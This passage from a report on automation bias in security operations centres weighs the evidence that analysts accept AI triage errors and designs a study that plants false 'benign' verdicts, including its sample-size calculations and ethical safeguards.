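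The experiment shows that specialists can give up a correct judgment when a machine disagrees. It is weaker evidence of how often SOC analysts would. Nobody repeated the task without AI, and an expert who first estimated 24% might have said 27% two weeks later even without it. The AI also made substantial errors on about half of the images, which may have kept people alert. Pathologists in the experiment could only look at the image again, while an analyst who doubts a verdict can search another log.

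This 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, whereas the 46% in the phishing trial is the share of the agent's planted misses that analysts accepted. The two figures therefore do not show that pathologists are more careful than analysts. Across all 25 emails, the extra missed attacks in the phishing trial amount to only about 1% of judgments.

### Why such studies are rare

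Researchers need a SOC's most sensitive records and usually can't share them afterwards. Banstola and colleagues worked under a non-disclosure agreement and could not release the tickets or even the agent's code, because the agent's instructions reveal which sources the SOC checks and where its detection has gaps. Other researchers therefore cannot recheck the verdicts or run the same agent elsewhere.

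Analysts are also few and busy. Only ten worked at the university's SOC while the agent was open to colleagues, and six used it. One left a week after getting access, another left partway through, and a third joined for the last two weeks. The researchers wanted to disturb the SOC as little as possible and concluded that controlled experiments "were not feasible". *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a study in which students would stand in for most of the analysts, but still leaves it for later because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

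Voluntary use makes field results harder to interpret, partly because analysts choose the tickets. The university's agent also had no official approval, so analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them more cautious than they would be with a tool management had endorsed.

The assistant rarely stays the same long enough to study, as the changes to the university's agent showed. Forbidding updates may leave analysts with an outdated tool, but if researchers allow updates, a change in behaviour could be due to either the people or the software.

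Even a SOC that solved all these problems would see too few missed attacks for a study. If 1% of alerts are attacks and the assistant misses 5% of them, it misses one attack in every 2,000 alerts. Collecting 36 such errors would take 72,000 alerts, or 3,600 analyst working days at 20 alerts a day. The researchers would also have to find out which alerts the assistant had got wrong, which is hard because an unnoticed attack looks like any other closed ticket.

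### A study that would fill the gap

Researchers can make up for the shortage of missed attacks by planting wrong verdicts, as Bono did. A better study would keep that method and add a larger number of experienced analysts, realistic investigations and a second test after months of use. Thurner and colleagues similarly recommend comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without an assistant, while varying whether the assistant shows reasoning, sources or confidence. It would be sensible to leave those variations for later, because each one needs more participants.

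The study could work as follows:

1. An independent funder pays for it, and the researchers publish their hypotheses and rules for excluding participants before they start. Such rules matter because Bono, for example, removed 13 people for scoring below 40%.
2. Several SOCs supply analysts and copies of closed alerts with the surrounding logs. Some test cases are common to everyone. Others come from the analyst's own SOC, so that local knowledge can help.
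3. Testers create the attacks, so the right answers are known. For harmless cases, two outside investigators reach a verdict without seeing the assistant's, and the researchers drop any case on which they cannot agree.
4. Researchers randomly assign half of the experienced analysts and half of the juniors to work with the assistant. Everyone else gets the same cases and tools without it.
5. Most of the assistant's drafts are right, but each person with the assistant also gets one that calls an attack benign. The control group judges the same attacks without a draft.
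6. The assisted group then uses the assistant in daily work for six months, while the others continue without it. Everyone returns for a second test with new cases.

The researchers should save the drafts before the test, so that a model update can't change them halfway through. Where possible, the planted errors should be attacks that the assistant really missed, unlike those in the phishing trial.

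The main results would be the share of planted errors that analysts miss, the share of correct drafts they accept, and the time they take. Together, the first two would show how well the analysts' trust is calibrated. The researchers should also record which logs each analyst opened, because analysts who misjudge the evidence need different help from those who never check it.

Recording experience properly would take little effort. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend objective indicators, such as years of work, role and certificates, instead of people's ratings of their own knowledge. The phishing trial suggests also recording how many alerts of the type being studied each person has handled in the past month.

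The second test is the most valuable part, because a short session can't give people realistic experience of a reliable tool. A session would need 19 recognised attacks for every missed one to show that an assistant catches 95% of attacks. If attacks made up 5% of the queue, those 20 attacks would require 400 alerts. Six months of daily work would give analysts this experience without distorting the test. Some people in the control group will probably try the assistant on a colleague's screen. To prevent this, the researchers might have to assign whole SOCs instead of individuals, which would require more participants.

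### How many analysts would it need?

The answer depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that does not exist (the significance level) and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). If each person judges one planted error, *p*₁ is the share missed without the assistant and *p*₂ the share missed with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

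*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For the rates in the phishing trial, 17% and 46%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.141 + 0.248) / 0.084, or about 36 people per group. A rise from 17% to 27% would still matter a great deal to a bank, but detecting it would take about 265 people per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

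| What the study should detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Misses rising from 17% to 46% | 36 | 72 |
| Misses rising from 17% to 27% | 265 | 530 |
| A rise to 46% among juniors but only 27% among experienced analysts | 158 | 632 |

The last row covers whether experience protects people. Testing this requires four groups, because researchers have to compare the assistant's effect on juniors with its effect on experienced analysts, and both effects are uncertain.

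By the same formula, the phishing trial was large enough to detect a rise of about 24 points across all its participants. But the control group and the group with verdicts each included only 19 people with more than three years' experience. Among them, a rise would have had to be about 40 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The trial is therefore good evidence that analysts in general can be misled, but very weak evidence about experienced ones.

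Recruiting enough participants would be harder than paying them. On Bono's pay scale, which ran from $35 to $85 for a completed session, participants would earn about $46 on average. Paying 632 people for one session each would cost about $29,000, but the study would need the entire staff of about 63 ten-person SOCs.

The study would need fewer people if each person judged more planted errors. Suppose everyone judged four, one in each of four sessions, and the correlation between one person's results was 0.2. The study would then need 40% as many people, or about 63 in each of the four groups. If a quarter of them changed jobs before the second test, the researchers would have to start with about 84 per group, or 336 in total. That is a large study, but a national cybersecurity agency or a group of universities could organise it.

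A small pilot should come first, because the 17% applies only to one set of phishing emails. If unaided analysts missed 40% of the attacks in a harder set, detecting a rise in that share to 50% would take about 384 people per group. The number of people needed to measure how the assistant's effect changed between the two tests would require a separate calculation, and would depend on how consistent each person's results were.

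### Is it ethical to plant alerts in a live queue?

Analysts who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than usual. Planting test cases among their real alerts would give a better picture of ordinary behaviour, but it could harm people who never agreed to take part. If the assistant's verdict on a real alert were changed to "benign", this could help an intruder, so researchers should attach false verdicts only to harmless attacks that their own testers have simulated.

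An analyst who believes a simulated attack is real might shut down a server, lock an employee's account or wake a colleague at night. Someone on each shift therefore has to know which alerts are planted and be able to step in before anyone acts on them. The researchers should stop planting alerts during a real incident. After each test, they should mark its tickets as simulated so that the tickets don't end up in the SOC's statistics or train the assistant to treat the attack as benign.

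Planted alerts would take up little time. One per analyst per month, at 15 minutes each, adds up to an hour and a half per analyst over six months. A badly understaffed SOC might still reasonably refuse, because that time comes out of real investigations.

Consent is harder, because a test is of little use if analysts know exactly when it will happen, but secret testing by an employer could destroy their trust in both the researchers and the assistant. A fair compromise is to tell them that a few alerts over the next six months will be tests, let them decline without giving their manager a reason, and explain each test soon after it ends. They might be more careful for the first week or two, but few people could keep that up for six months.

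Managers should not see individual results, because an analyst who could lose a promotion for missing a planted attack has not really volunteered and will probably check everything twice. Banstola and colleagues planted no alerts, but their safeguards are a good starting point. The university's ethics board approved the study, analysts gave their consent, and managers had no access to the agent's logs. In a SOC of ten, even a published average for "senior analysts" might identify two people, so the researchers should combine results from several SOCs before releasing them.
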